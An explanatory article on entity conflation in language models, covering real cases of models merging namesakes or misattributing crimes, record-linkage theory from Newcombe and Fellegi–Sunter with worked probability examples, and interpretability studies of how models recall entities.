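# Entity conflation in language models and the lessons of record linkage

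## What it means for a model to merge two people

Entity conflation is the error of treating two distinct people or things as one, so that facts about one are attributed to the other. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make this error when they write about people who share a name or a social or professional circle. Statisticians have studied it since the 1950s in work on record linkage, because joining two files of people without a common identifier carries the same risk.

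In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an openly available model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in December 1970. The model described a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every statement in the model's paragraph, but the statements don't all describe the same man.

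Readers can't detect the error from the text alone, since a man can die in his thirties. A fact-checker who checks each statement separately will pass them all, which is why Chiang and Lee later built a metric for such cases. Another of their examples combines three men called John Hemming into one plausible biography. It describes the explorer and historian of the Amazon, but gives him a second Hemming's grammar school and a third Hemming's physics degree from Oxford.

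### Entities, mentions and the two ways to get them wrong

Chiang and Lee define an entity as a real-world object that a proper noun can denote. In their study, every entity is a person with a Wikipedia page. A mention is a place in a text that refers to an entity, and the same entity can have many mentions in different forms ("Dick Hanley", "Hanley", "the coach"). Namesakes are different people who share a name.

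There are two ways to be wrong about whether two mentions refer to the same person. A false merge treats two people as one, which results in conflation. A false split treats one person as two, which divides that person's facts between two incomplete biographies.

Both mistakes appear when researchers write down what a language model has learned. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, repeatedly questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and stored the answers as a knowledge base, a collection of short subject–relation–object statements. Earlier projects of this kind had identified each entity by its name alone, which merges Munich the city with the 2005 film *Munich* and splits one place into "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region". After resolving such cases, Hu and colleagues had about 1.6 million entities, of which 131,990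 shared their label with at least one other. More than 300 entities were labelled "Faculty of Law", one per university.

Among people, shared names are common enough that a name by itself often settles very little. Binette and Steorts (2022), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a review of record linkage, cite a count from MEDLINE, the US database of medical papers. Of 15.3 million papers, 15,980 had an author listed as "J. Lee", and more than two thirds of all authors shared their listed name with someone else. (Initials make collisions more frequent than full names would.)

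### Errors that look like conflation

A model can make a false statement about a person without drawing on facts about anyone else. The law professor Jonathan Turley learned that ChatGPT had accused him of harassing a student on a class trip to Alaska, citing a *Washington Post* article. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?*, there was no trip, no accusation and no article. As far as anyone has found, the claims are true of nobody, so this is invention. In conflation, the facts always come from another real person.

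It can be hard to tell whether a model has merged two people or invented the details. When a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was, it described a father whose two young sons had died in a pond near Trondheim and who had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Government Technology reports that Holmen committed no such crime and that his sons are alive. The story looks invented, but to be certain, someone would have to rule out a real case elsewhere with those details. Invention is harder to confirm than conflation because an investigator can prove conflation by naming the person the details came from, but can only infer invention from a search that finds no such person.

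Giving an outdated fact is also different from merging two people. A model that names someone's previous employer as their current one is describing the right person, but its information is out of date. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists outdated training data among the previously described causes of error and distinguishes it from the paper's own subject, in which a model wrongly combines facts that are all true.

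The error most easily confused with conflation is answering about one namesake without saying which one. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) distinguish the two errors in *AmbigDocs* with a question about where "Judge Day" was born. The name fits three judges, born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. A complete answer pairs each judge's full name with his state. If a model answers only "Alabama", they call the answer ambiguous because it is true of one Judge Day but the reader cannot tell which. They call an answer merged if it gives two or three states without full names, and they regard this as the most problematic outcome. They are more lenient towards ambiguous answers. When one person is far better known than others with the same name, answering about that person may serve the reader better than not answering.

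An ambiguous answer can still lead a reader to falsely merge two people. A reader who has the Ohio judge in mind will take "Alabama" to be about him.

### Shared names and shared contexts

A shared name is the obvious cause of conflation, and sharing part of a name can be enough. The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026) describes how Google's AI-generated search summary attributed the criminal record of another man to the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, though the two shared only a surname. MacIsaac lost a concert over it and wants to sue.

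When two people have identical full names, the name contains no information that could separate them. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark built from sources on the Mongol world, includes five pairs of different historical people whose names look exactly alike. Five models had to judge from the names alone whether each pair was one person, and none got any pair right. Five pairs is a tiny sample, but the result hardly depends on its size, because better spelling rules or transliteration cannot recover a difference that the names do not contain. Dates, kinship and political setting can supply the missing information.

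A model can also mix up facts about people with quite different names if they appear in the same context. Martin Bernklau spent years reporting on criminal trials in Germany. When he typed his name and location into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, it presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered (Nieman Lab, 2024). The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a mortician who exploited grieving women. These facts probably belonged to several defendants in the trials he had reported on.

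ChatGPT also named the Australian mayor Brian Hood as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal. He had been the whistleblower, as *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) notes. An investigator and the criminal he investigated appear in the same articles, among the same words, and often only a verb or a preposition marks who did what. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) gives a similar explanation for ChatGPT's false claim that the legal scholar Mark Lemley had misappropriated trade secrets. Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets, so the model might associate him with them, and from there with stealing them.

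One mechanism that could produce such answers is knowledge overshadowing, which *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) defines as the suppression of rarer knowledge by more frequent knowledge when both are tied to the same background. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un", because the country outweighed the profession. They also found the effect in models they had trained only on true statements, so a model can conflate two people even when its training data contains nothing false about either.

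### Memory and retrieved documents

Conflation can happen when a model answers from memory or when it uses retrieved documents. Model memory, also called parametric knowledge, is what the model can state from its weights alone, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Retrieved documents are texts that a search program fetches and gives to the model along with the question.

The model wrote the Hanley biography from retrieved text. Chiang and Lee gave it five Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each and told it to use nothing else. They kept the page titles, including the parentheses, but the model merged the two men even with a label such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" in the prompt. Human annotators also checked 100 paragraphs that the same model wrote about various ambiguous names. On average, the facts in a paragraph came from 1.7 people, but a reader with no outside knowledge could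 distinguish only 1.0. For the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, the two figures were nearly equal, at 2.3 and 2.2. All of these models are old, and their rates should not be applied to current ones.

From here on, the main subject is memory, but much of the direct evidence comes from retrieval, because a researcher running a retrieval experiment has every document the model used and can trace each fact to its source. A model's training text is usually too large for that, and often secret. Extending the Hanley case to memory is therefore an inference, though it seems a reasonable one, since a model that mixes up two labelled pages side by side has no obvious protection against mixing up two men whose pages appeared, unlabelled, months apart in its training. We cannot infer from this how often it happens, and well-known people may be mixed up less often in memory because thousands of training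 texts distinguish them. News reports on MacIsaac and Bernklau add little, because Google's summaries and Copilot both combine web search with a trained model, and the reports do not establish which part failed.

A model's memory has nothing like a file number. During training, the model reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This step is repeated an enormous number of times, and nobody ever assigns a number to a person. A sentence about Hanley the swimmer and a sentence about Hanley the coach both change what the model does with the string "Dick Hanley", and only the surrounding words can distinguish the two men. Hu and colleagues call the problem structural because models learn from surface strings without stable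 identifiers for what the strings denote. A plain request for facts about "Munich" could mean the city or the film, so their remedy was to attach a short description to the name each time they asked.

How well the surrounding text separates two people presumably depends on how much text there is about each. A few people appear in millions of documents, while the great majority, known as the long tail, appear only a few times or not at all. The tail now starts with more obscure people than it used to. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three models on a sample of public figures and found that they recognised nearly all of them, including those in the third with the fewest page views. For the figures they recognised, their answers on gender and age were right more than 97 percent of the time. A long-tail entity today is therefore less likely to be a minor celebrity than someone like a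 regional court reporter. A model's memory also includes entities this obscure. Of the 1,000 entities Hu and colleagues checked from their knowledge base, 36.8 percent had no entry in Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, and the missing ones clustered in the tail.

### Record linkage

The term record linkage goes back to Halbert Dunn, who wrote in 1946 that each person creates a "Book of Life" out of birth, marriage, health and death records, and that linkage assembles the pages. Dunn thought of this as a matter of logistics, to be solved by giving everyone a birth certificate number and using it on every record. Many files have no such number, and in 1959 Howard Newcombe and his colleagues published the first automatic method for linking records without one. They wanted to find the parents' marriage for each of 34,138 births in British Columbia by searching 114,471 marriage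 records. As Binette and Steorts recount, the files shared names, initials, birthplaces and some ages, and no single item was fully reliable. The method found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of its links were wrong. In the terms defined above, the wrong links are false merges, and the missed 1.7 percent of true matches are false splits.

One pair of records from Newcombe's work is enough to follow the procedure.

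1. **Select pairs.** The two files allow about 3.9 billion pairs, far too many for a computer that linked ten records a minute. Newcombe compared only records whose surnames had the same code in Soundex, a scheme that groups names by sound. A husband called Ayad on the marriage record and one called Ayot on the birth record both receive the code A300, so this pair stays in.
2. **Compare.** The wife's surname is Barr on both records. The husband's initials agree, and so do both birth provinces. The wife's initials are M. T. on one record and B. T. on the other.
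3. **Weigh.** Each agreement or disagreement counts for or against a match, and a rare agreement counts for more than a common one. The resulting numbers are match weights.
4. **Decide.** If the total is high enough, the two records become a link.
5. **Review.** Pairs that fall in between go to a human clerk.

In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned Newcombe's practice into a theory that included clerical review. Newcombe had used a single threshold, so every pair was either linked or not. Fellegi and Sunter added a third outcome, the possible link, for pairs with too little evidence to merge or separate them. Their rule keeps the rates of false links and missed links below limits the user chooses, while leaving as few pairs as possible for a clerk to review.

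Even a clerk cannot always tell whether two records describe the same person. After the civil war in El Salvador, a United Nations truth commission collected reports of victims, often from several witnesses to the same killing. Binette and Steorts reproduce two entries with the same date of death and the same municipality, one for Julian Andres Ramos Rojas and one for "Jiliam Rmaos". The entries may describe one man whose name was garbled by a scanning error, or a father and son.

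The method has spread to most fields that keep lists of people. The US Census Bureau uses it to find residents counted twice, such as students listed at both their university and their parents' home. Medical researchers have linked a cancer registry to insurance claims, and historians use it to follow people from one archive to another. Binette and Steorts add a last stage, canonicalization, which condenses all of a person's records into one representative entry. If the links are wrong, the entry describes someone who does not exist, and the Dick Hanley biography looks very much like such an entry.

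That comparison is an analogy, and little published work applies linkage theory directly to model memory. A language model has no separate step in which it selects a pair of Hanleys, weighs the evidence and decides, so "false merge" describes the outcome as if there had been a decision. The analogy also fits one route into conflation much better than the other. Linkage usually begins with names that look or sound alike, which suits the Hanleys and the Hemmings, but a clerk working through Newcombe's files would never have compared Martin Bernklau's record with a defendant's.

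## Weighing the evidence that two mentions are the same person

Newcombe linked records by adding up weights for their agreements and disagreements. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, worked out how large each weight should be and how large a total justifies a link. Their theory is still in use. According to the UK Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, the ministry's software compares names, birth dates and addresses in prison, probation and court files, and computes the probability that two records describe the same person. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the software gives both records the same new identifier. The ministry runs this linkage every week (Ministry of Justice, 2026).

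### Turning agreements into weights

The theory starts from a comparison vector, the list of results from comparing two records item by item. A result can be plain ("surnames disagree"), specific ("surnames agree and both are Brown"), or simply that an item is missing. The decision depends only on this vector, so two pairs of records with the same vector always get the same treatment.

Each possible result has an m-probability, which is the chance of that result when the records describe the same person, and a u-probability, which is its chance when they describe different people. Records of the same person don't always agree, because records contain mistakes and people change jobs and addresses. Winkler reported in *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (2006) that in census data from St Louis, a quarter of first names and 15 percent of last names differed by at least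 one character between records of the same person. Records of different people sometimes agree by coincidence.

The match weight is the base-2 logarithm of the probability of a result if the two mentions are the same person, divided by its probability if they are different people. For an item that either agrees or disagrees, m is the probability of agreement if they are the same person and u is the probability if they are different people. Agreement adds log2(m/u) to the total, and disagreement adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. A weight of 1 means the result is twice as likely if the mentions are the same person as if they are different people, and a weight of 10 means it is about a thousand times as likely. A missing item has a weight of zero.

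Suppose two passages each mention a petroleum engineer in Aberdeen, and both give the same name. For the name, u is the chance that the names would match if the passages were about different people. The figures below are illustrative.

| Item | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, if common | 0.95 | 1/500 | +8.9 | −4.3 |
| Name, if rare | 0.95 | 1/100,000 | +16.5 | −4.3 |
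| Field of work | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| City | 0.7 | 0.02 | +5.1 | −1.7 |

A different city counts only slightly against a match, because people move and 30 percent of true matches disagree on city. If the name is common and all three items agree, the total weight is 20.5. Full agreement is then about 1.5 million times as likely if the mentions refer to the same person as if they refer to different people.

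### Prior odds

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a match, which are the odds before anyone compares the passages, by the ratio m/u for the whole vector. If the second passage could just as well be about any of a million other people, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000. Even a ratio of 1.5 million then gives odds of only about 1.5 to 1, or a match probability of 0.60. With the rare name, the odds are about 299 to 1 and the probability is 0.997.

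Counting people gives the same answer. Among a million other people, about 2,000 have the common name. About 20 of those work in the field, and an average of 0.4 of them live in the city. The right person would agree on all three items with probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.6. The expected number of matches is therefore about 0.6 from the right person and 0.4 from everyone else. With the rare name, only 10 other people share it, and the expected number of wrong matches falls to 0.002.

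Without the field and the city, even the rare name is weak evidence. Ten other people have it, so the match probability from the name alone is about 1 in 11, compared with about 1 in 2,000 for the common name.

### Two thresholds and three outcomes

Fellegi and Sunter set their thresholds from limits on error rates, not from this probability. The user chooses the largest share of non-matching pairs that the rule may wrongly link and the largest share of matching pairs that it may wrongly separate. The rule ranks all possible comparison vectors by weight, then links pairs from the top of the list until it reaches the first limit and rejects pairs from the bottom until it reaches the second. The pairs in between are possible links.

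With three items there are eight vectors. The next table ranks them for the common name, with limits of 4 in 10 million for false links and 4.7 percent for missed ones. (These limits fall exactly between two vectors. When a limit falls inside one, the full theorem settles that vector partly by a random draw.)

| Items that agree | Share of true matches | Number per million non-matches | Weight | Outcome |
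|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, field, city | 59.9% | 0.4 | 20.5 | Link |
| Name, field | 25.7% | 20 | 13.7 | Possible link |
| Name, city | 6.7% | 40 | 10.7 | Possible link |
| Field, city | 3.2% | 200 | 7.3 | Possible link |
| Name | 2.9% | 1,940 | 3.9 | Non-link |
| Field | 1.4% | 9,780 | 0.5 | Non-link |
| City | 0.4% | 19,760 | −2.5 | Non-link |
| None | 0.2% | 968,260 | −9.3 | Non-link |

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates leaves fewer matches, or fewer non-matches, undecided in the middle band. Linking all pairs with a given comparison vector settles a share m of the true matches but falsely links a share u of the non-matches. Linking the vectors with the highest m/u first therefore settles the most matches for a given rate of false links. Because it ranks vectors by this ratio, the rule is a likelihood-ratio test.

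The limits are rates within each group, so the prior odds appear nowhere in the theorem or its proof. Fellegi and Sunter point this out, and the omission can badly mislead a user. If there are a million non-matches for every match, the rule makes 0.4 false links for every 0.6 true ones with a false-link rate of only 4 in 10 million, so 40 percent of its links are wrong. A user who cares about that percentage has to include the prior odds, either by setting the threshold on the match probability or by deriving it from how harmful each kind of error is.

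The theorem also assumes that m and u are correct and that the decision depends only on the pair's own comparison vector, but neither assumption is safe in practice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding weights is valid only if the items are independent among true matches and, separately, among non-matches. An error in one item of a true match must not make an error in another more likely, and one coincidental agreement between non-matches must not make another more likely. Fellegi and Sunter assumed independence only within each group. Items can't be independent across all pairs together, because true matches tend to agree on everything at once.

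The second condition fails for the engineers because petroleum engineers cluster in oil cities such as Aberdeen. Suppose that 20 percent of different people who share this field also share the city, compared with 2 percent of people in general. The ratio for the city is then 0.7/0.2, and its weight falls from 5.1 to 1.8. In the head count, 4 of the 20 namesakes in the field live in the city, up from 0.4 in the earlier calculation. The match probability for the common name drops from 0.60 to 0.13. The two passages still agree on everything, but the shared field already accounted for most of the evidence that the city seemed to add.

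Treating overlapping details as independent overstates the evidence for a match, and the error grows with each detail. Suppose five details, such as an oil-company employer and a talk at a drilling conference, each agree ten times as often among true matches as among random non-matches. Treating them as independent multiplies the odds of a match by 100,000, but if all five follow from the person's profession, the correct factor is close to 10. More documents about the same context don't help, since they mostly supply details of the kind the first one already implied.

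This may be relevant to the merging of people who share only a context. Martin Bernklau and the defendants he wrote about were linked to the same court, region, dates and crimes because they had been at the same trials. If these agreements were added up as if they were independent, they could outweigh a difference in names. This is an inference from the theory that linkage researchers have not tested on language models.

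Fellegi and Sunter believed that their method was "quite robust" to dependence as long as the files contained enough identifying information to link them. The example supports this for the rare name, where the clustering lowers the probability only from 0.997 to 0.97. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 study by Xu and colleagues that also supports it. Models that allowed for dependence made little difference when the items discriminated well between people, but matched records more accurately when the items discriminated poorly, as they do for common names in a crowded field.

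### Why a rare name counts for more

Newcombe already gave rare names extra weight, and the theory shows how much extra weight to give them. If a fraction p of the population has a certain name, two records of the same person will both contain it with probability of about p. Records of two unrelated people will both contain it with probability p × p. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 1/p. Misspellings lower both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A match on a name that one person in 100 has adds 6.6 points, and a match on a name that one in 100,000 has adds 16.6.

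Winkler (2000), in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, refined this for the US Census Bureau by counting pairs. If each of two files contains 100 Smiths, 10,000 pairs agree on the name and at most 100 can be true matches. If each file contains one Zabrinsky, only one pair agrees, and Winkler assumes a two-thirds chance that it is a match. Spelling mistakes distort these counts because they make a name look rarer than it is. For a name that occurs nine times in each file, the ratio of matching to non-matching pairs is 0.125. If only six of the nine are spelled correctly in each file, the ratio appears to be 0.2, and the name gets more weight than it should.

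Winkler tried the method on two 20,000-record files from Los Angeles. Plain agree-or-disagree weights produced 12,455 links, and frequency-based weights produced 13,136. Most of the extra links were pairs with rare names that disagreed on a moderate number of other items. He aimed to keep false links below one percent, but he had to set the threshold by judgment because nobody knew which pairs were true matches.

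The method helped much less on two files from St Louis. The smaller file had 2,777 records, of which 2,153 had no telephone number, and many ages and addresses were wrong. Frequency-based weights produced 322 links, compared with 328 for plain weights, but raised the number of possible links from 157 to 269. The added pairs agreed on a fairly rare first and last name and little else. Sending them to a clerk seems right, because a rare name alone proves little.

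How rare a name is also depends on the population. Martinez, as Winkler notes, is common in Los Angeles but uncommon in Minneapolis, so agreement on it is much stronger evidence in Minneapolis. For two mentions in a text, the relevant frequency is the name's frequency among the people the text could plausibly be about. A surname that is rare worldwide may be common among the engineers of one city, so agreement on it may be weaker evidence than it seems. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, observe that frequency weights are most useful for infrequent values, such as rare names, but that these frequencies are difficult to estimate without some smoothing.

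### Estimating m and u without labels

The example assumed values for m and u, but in real files someone has to estimate them, and correctly labelled pairs are expensive and seldom available. Estimation is possible without labels because the observed frequency of any comparison vector mixes matching and non-matching pairs. If p is the share of pairs that match, that frequency is p times the vector's m plus (1 − p) times its u. For three independent items, Fellegi and Sunter derived seven equations for seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u and the number of matches.

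The usual method now is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which works in rounds. Winkler (2000) describes it in *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*.

1. Guess starting values for p and for the m and u of each item.
2. With these values, compute the match probability of every pair.
3. Re-estimate m, u and p, and count each pair in proportion to its probability. A pair at 0.60 counts as 0.60 of a match and 0.40 of a non-match. The new m for the city is the share of these fractional matches that agree on the city, and the new p is the average probability.
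4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values stop changing.

Each round produces estimates that fit the data at least as well as the last, but the process can settle on values that fit better than any nearby values but are not the best overall. Winkler therefore recommends running the process from several starting points.

A more serious weakness is that the algorithm sorts pairs into two groups that may not be matches and non-matches. Farley and Gutman point out in *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) that it will find two groups even if the files have no person in common. For example, it might put pairs from the same town in one group and all other pairs in the other. In *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, Sadinle (2016) repeats four conditions for good results that Winkler drew from experience with census files: more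 than 5 percent of the pairs should be matches, the two groups should be well separated, typing errors should be few, and there should be enough redundant items to make up for errors in the others.

The engineers' example has one match per million pairs, far below 5 percent, so EM would be usable there only after an earlier step had discarded nearly all the non-matches. The estimates also don't transfer well between places. The m for first names can differ considerably between a city and the suburb next to it, mainly because typing errors are more common in one file than in the other.

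The simple version of EM also assumes independence. Dasylva and colleagues, who worked mostly at Statistics Canada, report that this assumption has often biased the estimates. They give the example of first and last names, which are not independent in data about people. A model can include extra terms for items that go together, but it may then have too many unknowns for any amount of unlabelled data to determine. Dasylva and colleagues counted only a handful of studies in fifty years that had used such a model successfully without labelled pairs. They propose counting how many similar records each record has and estimating the error rates from those counts, which avoids the assumption.

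### Decisions that contradict one another

The Fellegi–Sunter rule classifies each pair of records separately, so it can make decisions that cannot all be correct. Suppose one file contains two similar records known to belong to different people, and both resemble a single record in a second file. The rule will probably link both to that record, which would imply that all three belong to the same person.

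In text, a vague mention could do the same damage. A sentence that says only that Dick Hanley was a Californian, for instance, might fit the swimmer and the coach equally well. A rule that linked it to both would merge the two men, although it had never compared them with each other. (Linkage researchers discuss the problem for files of records. The extension to passages of text is an inference.)

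Matthew Jaro, who worked on a 1985 test census in Tampa, chose all the links at once. His method finds the set of links with the highest total weight in which no record appears twice. Winkler illustrates the advantage with a household that one file lists as husband, wife, daughter and son, while the other omits the husband. A program that takes records in order and gives each its best remaining partner may link the husband to the wife, the wife to the daughter and the daughter to the son. Jaro's method links all three people correctly. Sadinle later proved that the set it chooses is also the most likely one, provided that the comparison vectors are independent given the true matches. That set can still include some very weak links, so Jaro then applied the Fellegi–Sunter threshold to it.

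Bayesian methods go further and compute probabilities for whole sets of links. Sadinle gives an example very close to the namesake problem. One file contains a John Doe born in 1990, with no day or month given. The other contains John M. Doe, John H. Doe and John G. Doe, all born in 1990 on different dates. Each pair is a plausible match by itself, but at most one can be correct, so in Sadinle's method the probabilities of the three matches can't add up to more than one. The method assigns a loss to each possible mistake and to leaving the record unresolved, and it leaves the record unresolved when that has the lowest expected loss.

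In the engineer example, suppose that two people share the rare name, the field and the city, and that a new passage agrees with both on all three. With the original independent weights, each pair taken separately has a match probability of 0.997. Those figures can't both be right, because the passage is about one person. When the two are treated as competing candidates, each has a probability of just under 0.5. A rule that considered only one of them would link the passage confidently and be wrong about half the time.

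For a long time such calculations were feasible only for small files. McVeigh, Spahn and Murray (2020), in *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking*, linked Californian voter lists from 1932 and 1936, each with more than 260,000 records, within hours on one computer. They saved time by concentrating the sampling on records whose links were in doubt. They wanted to know how many voters had changed party, and false links could distort the answer. A false link joins the records of two different people, and two randomly chosen voters from the two years shared a party only 49 percent of the time, so about half of false links would look like a change of party.

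One-to-one matching suits files that list each person once. It does not carry over directly to ordinary text, which may mention a person thousands of times, but all the decisions about a name must still be consistent with each other.

### What a correct weigher would do with a namesake

Suppose the passages about the two engineers also give birth years, and that birth years agree in 98 percent of true matches and 2 percent of non-matches. For the common name, the probability of a match was 0.13 after accounting for the clustering. It rises to 0.88 if the birth years agree and falls to 0.003 if they disagree. Even for the rare name, a disagreement lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.38. Birth year is so informative because it has little to do with profession or city, and anyone weighing the evidence correctly would look for facts like that before collecting more details about the oil industry.

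These calculations suggest a standard for language models, although the linkage literature does not itself make this application. The standard concerns only what a model writes, so applying it does not require finding weights or thresholds inside the model. Given the same surrounding facts, a model should be less likely to treat two mentions as the same person when the name is common than when it is rare. Further details from a context that the two people share should make little difference, but one clear conflict in dates should usually keep the mentions separate. When two known people fit a mention equally well, the answer should leave open which one is meant, as a clerk would with a possible link.

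Llama-2 conflated Dick Hanley the swimmer with Dick Hanley the coach, who had the same name but a different profession.

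## How a model's memory comes to merge two people

Anyone who compared the records would have kept the two Hanleys apart, because their dates and professions conflict. A model that answers from memory has only the words of the question and its trained weights, with no records to compare. Whether it confuses the two men depends on what it computes between reading the name and producing the fact.

### From a name to a fact

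Language models are stacks of layers, usually a few dozen. For every token of the text, the model keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network of thousands of neurons, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

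Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) traced how Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, recalls facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They ran a prompt about an entity the model knew and the same prompt about one it didn't, then copied internal vectors from the first run into the second and recorded which copies restored the right answer. They found that early attention heads merge the parts of a name into the vector at its last token. Later heads read the relevant attribute out of that vector and copy it to the end of the prompt, where the answer starts.

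When two people have the same name, the tokens are identical, so only the words around the name can make the two vectors differ. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, traced this process for an ordinary word in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with food and "The cold dog was" with an animal. Attention in the first layer copies "hot" onto "dog", a feed-forward network a few layers later writes the food meaning there, and an attention head in the next layer carries it to "was". When Tuomi replaced the vector at "dog" in an early layer with the one from the cold-dog prompt, Phi-2 continued the hot-dog prompt with "panting heavily". After the same replacement in layer 20, Phi-2 still continued with food, because the attention head had already carried that meaning to "was".

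For a namesake, information from the word "swimmer" or "coach" has to reach "Hanley" in the same way. These models process text from left to right, so in "Dick Hanley, the swimmer" the vector at "Hanley" contains nothing about swimming yet, and the model has to separate the two men at later tokens. In "the swimmer Dick Hanley" the description comes first, so the vector at "Hanley" can include it. It would take an experiment to find out whether the order changes how often models conflate people.

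Some models seem to have a very compact way of getting from a name to an entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, that neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 percent of 200 popular entities. When they reversed and tripled the signal of Obama's neuron, the model's recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, the effect was similarly specific to one entity.

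They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the vector of an average entity, and switching on one entity's neuron. The right answer was among the five most probable next tokens in 63.3 percent of 109 cases, compared with 1.8 percent when they switched on another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tried.

Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and the name of Paris in other languages led to the same neuron as "Paris". This protects against false splits, but it also means that the model discards small differences between names early on. In the list of 200 entities, Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues measured at the last token. A shared neuron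 therefore doesn't prove that the model confuses Helen of Troy with Troy, since other neurons may well distinguish them.

### Merged storage and misdirected recall

Two faults can produce the same conflated answer. In merged storage, the weights hold facts about both people under one name, with nothing to show which facts belong to whom. In misdirected recall, the weights hold two separable sets of facts, but the prompt leads the model to the wrong set. A more specific question can correct misdirected recall but not merged storage, because in that case the model never learned the distinction.

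Merged storage is most likely where the training text gives little reason to separate people. Training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. If two obscure chemists share a name and write similar papers, a model that treats them as one chemist predicts those papers almost as well as a model that separates them. (This is an inference from how training works.)

One can tell the faults apart by adding a distinguishing description to the question and checking whether the model then gives the right facts for each person. For the Hanleys, this means asking for the birth year of Dick Hanley the swimmer, and then for that of Dick Hanley the football coach. Two correct answers show that the model has stored the two men separately, so an earlier mix-up was misdirected recall.

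If the model gives 1936 both times, the result is harder to interpret. It may have merged the men, it may never have learned anything about the coach, or it may have ignored the description. Asking about a made-up Dick Hanley helps test the last possibility. If the model says that "Dick Hanley, the cellist" was also born in 1936, the description is having no effect. The question must also ask for a fact that nobody could guess from the description, so asking which sport the swimmer took part in would not be a useful test.

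### When a model knows both readings

In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) show how far to trust this test. They chose 49 names that can mean a company or something else, such as Apple, Amazon, Tesla and Boeing. They first confirmed that each of six models could describe each meaning when the prompt specified it, so merged storage could not explain any later failure.

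Next they found each model's preferred reading by asking it to sort a list of names into groups. If a model put Boeing under companies, they counted the company as its preferred reading. Finally, they asked for a property that only one reading has, such as a founding year or a date of birth, and checked whether the model had picked the right reading, but not whether the fact itself was correct. They added the type in half of the prompts, as in "company Apple". The averages over the six models were as follows.

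| Reading the question called for | Name only | Name with type |
|---|---|---|
| The model's preferred reading | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The other reading | 74.5% | 85.1% |

The hint removed almost all errors on the preferred reading but fewer than half of those on the other reading. When prompted for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral answered that Boeing was a corporation. Models seem to default to the more popular reading. Boeing's company page on Wikipedia is nearly 1.5 times as popular as its founder's, and no model gave the founder's date of birth when the prompt used only the name "Boeing". For Tesla and Disney, where the person is better known than the company, the models tended to choose the person.

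Passing the description test is therefore good evidence that a model holds both people, but failing it is only weak evidence that the model has merged them. Models failed about 15 percent of the hinted questions about the less preferred reading even though they knew that reading. Error rates have probably fallen since, because the models dated from 2022 to 2024 and Llama 3, one of the two strongest, made no such errors with the hint. Namesakes may be harder, however, because the word "person", which separates a founder from his company, cannot separate two men called Dick Hanley.

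Asking the model directly whether a name has two meanings works less well. Only Llama 3 identified all 49 names as ambiguous, although all six models could describe both readings. Yes-or-no questions about facts were also unreliable. GPT-3.5 answered no when asked whether Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that date as his birthday.

### Knowledge overshadowing

Sedova and colleagues could only estimate popularity, because they had no access to most of the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues controlled popularity directly by training models from scratch on artificial statements, in which common and rare statements shared some tokens and differed in others. For example, "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" share "Happy" but are distinguished by "New" and "Groundhog". A model that neglects "Groundhog" when predicting the next word will write "Happy Groundhog Year".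 In the main experiment the tokens were random, so the models could not use anything they had learned elsewhere.

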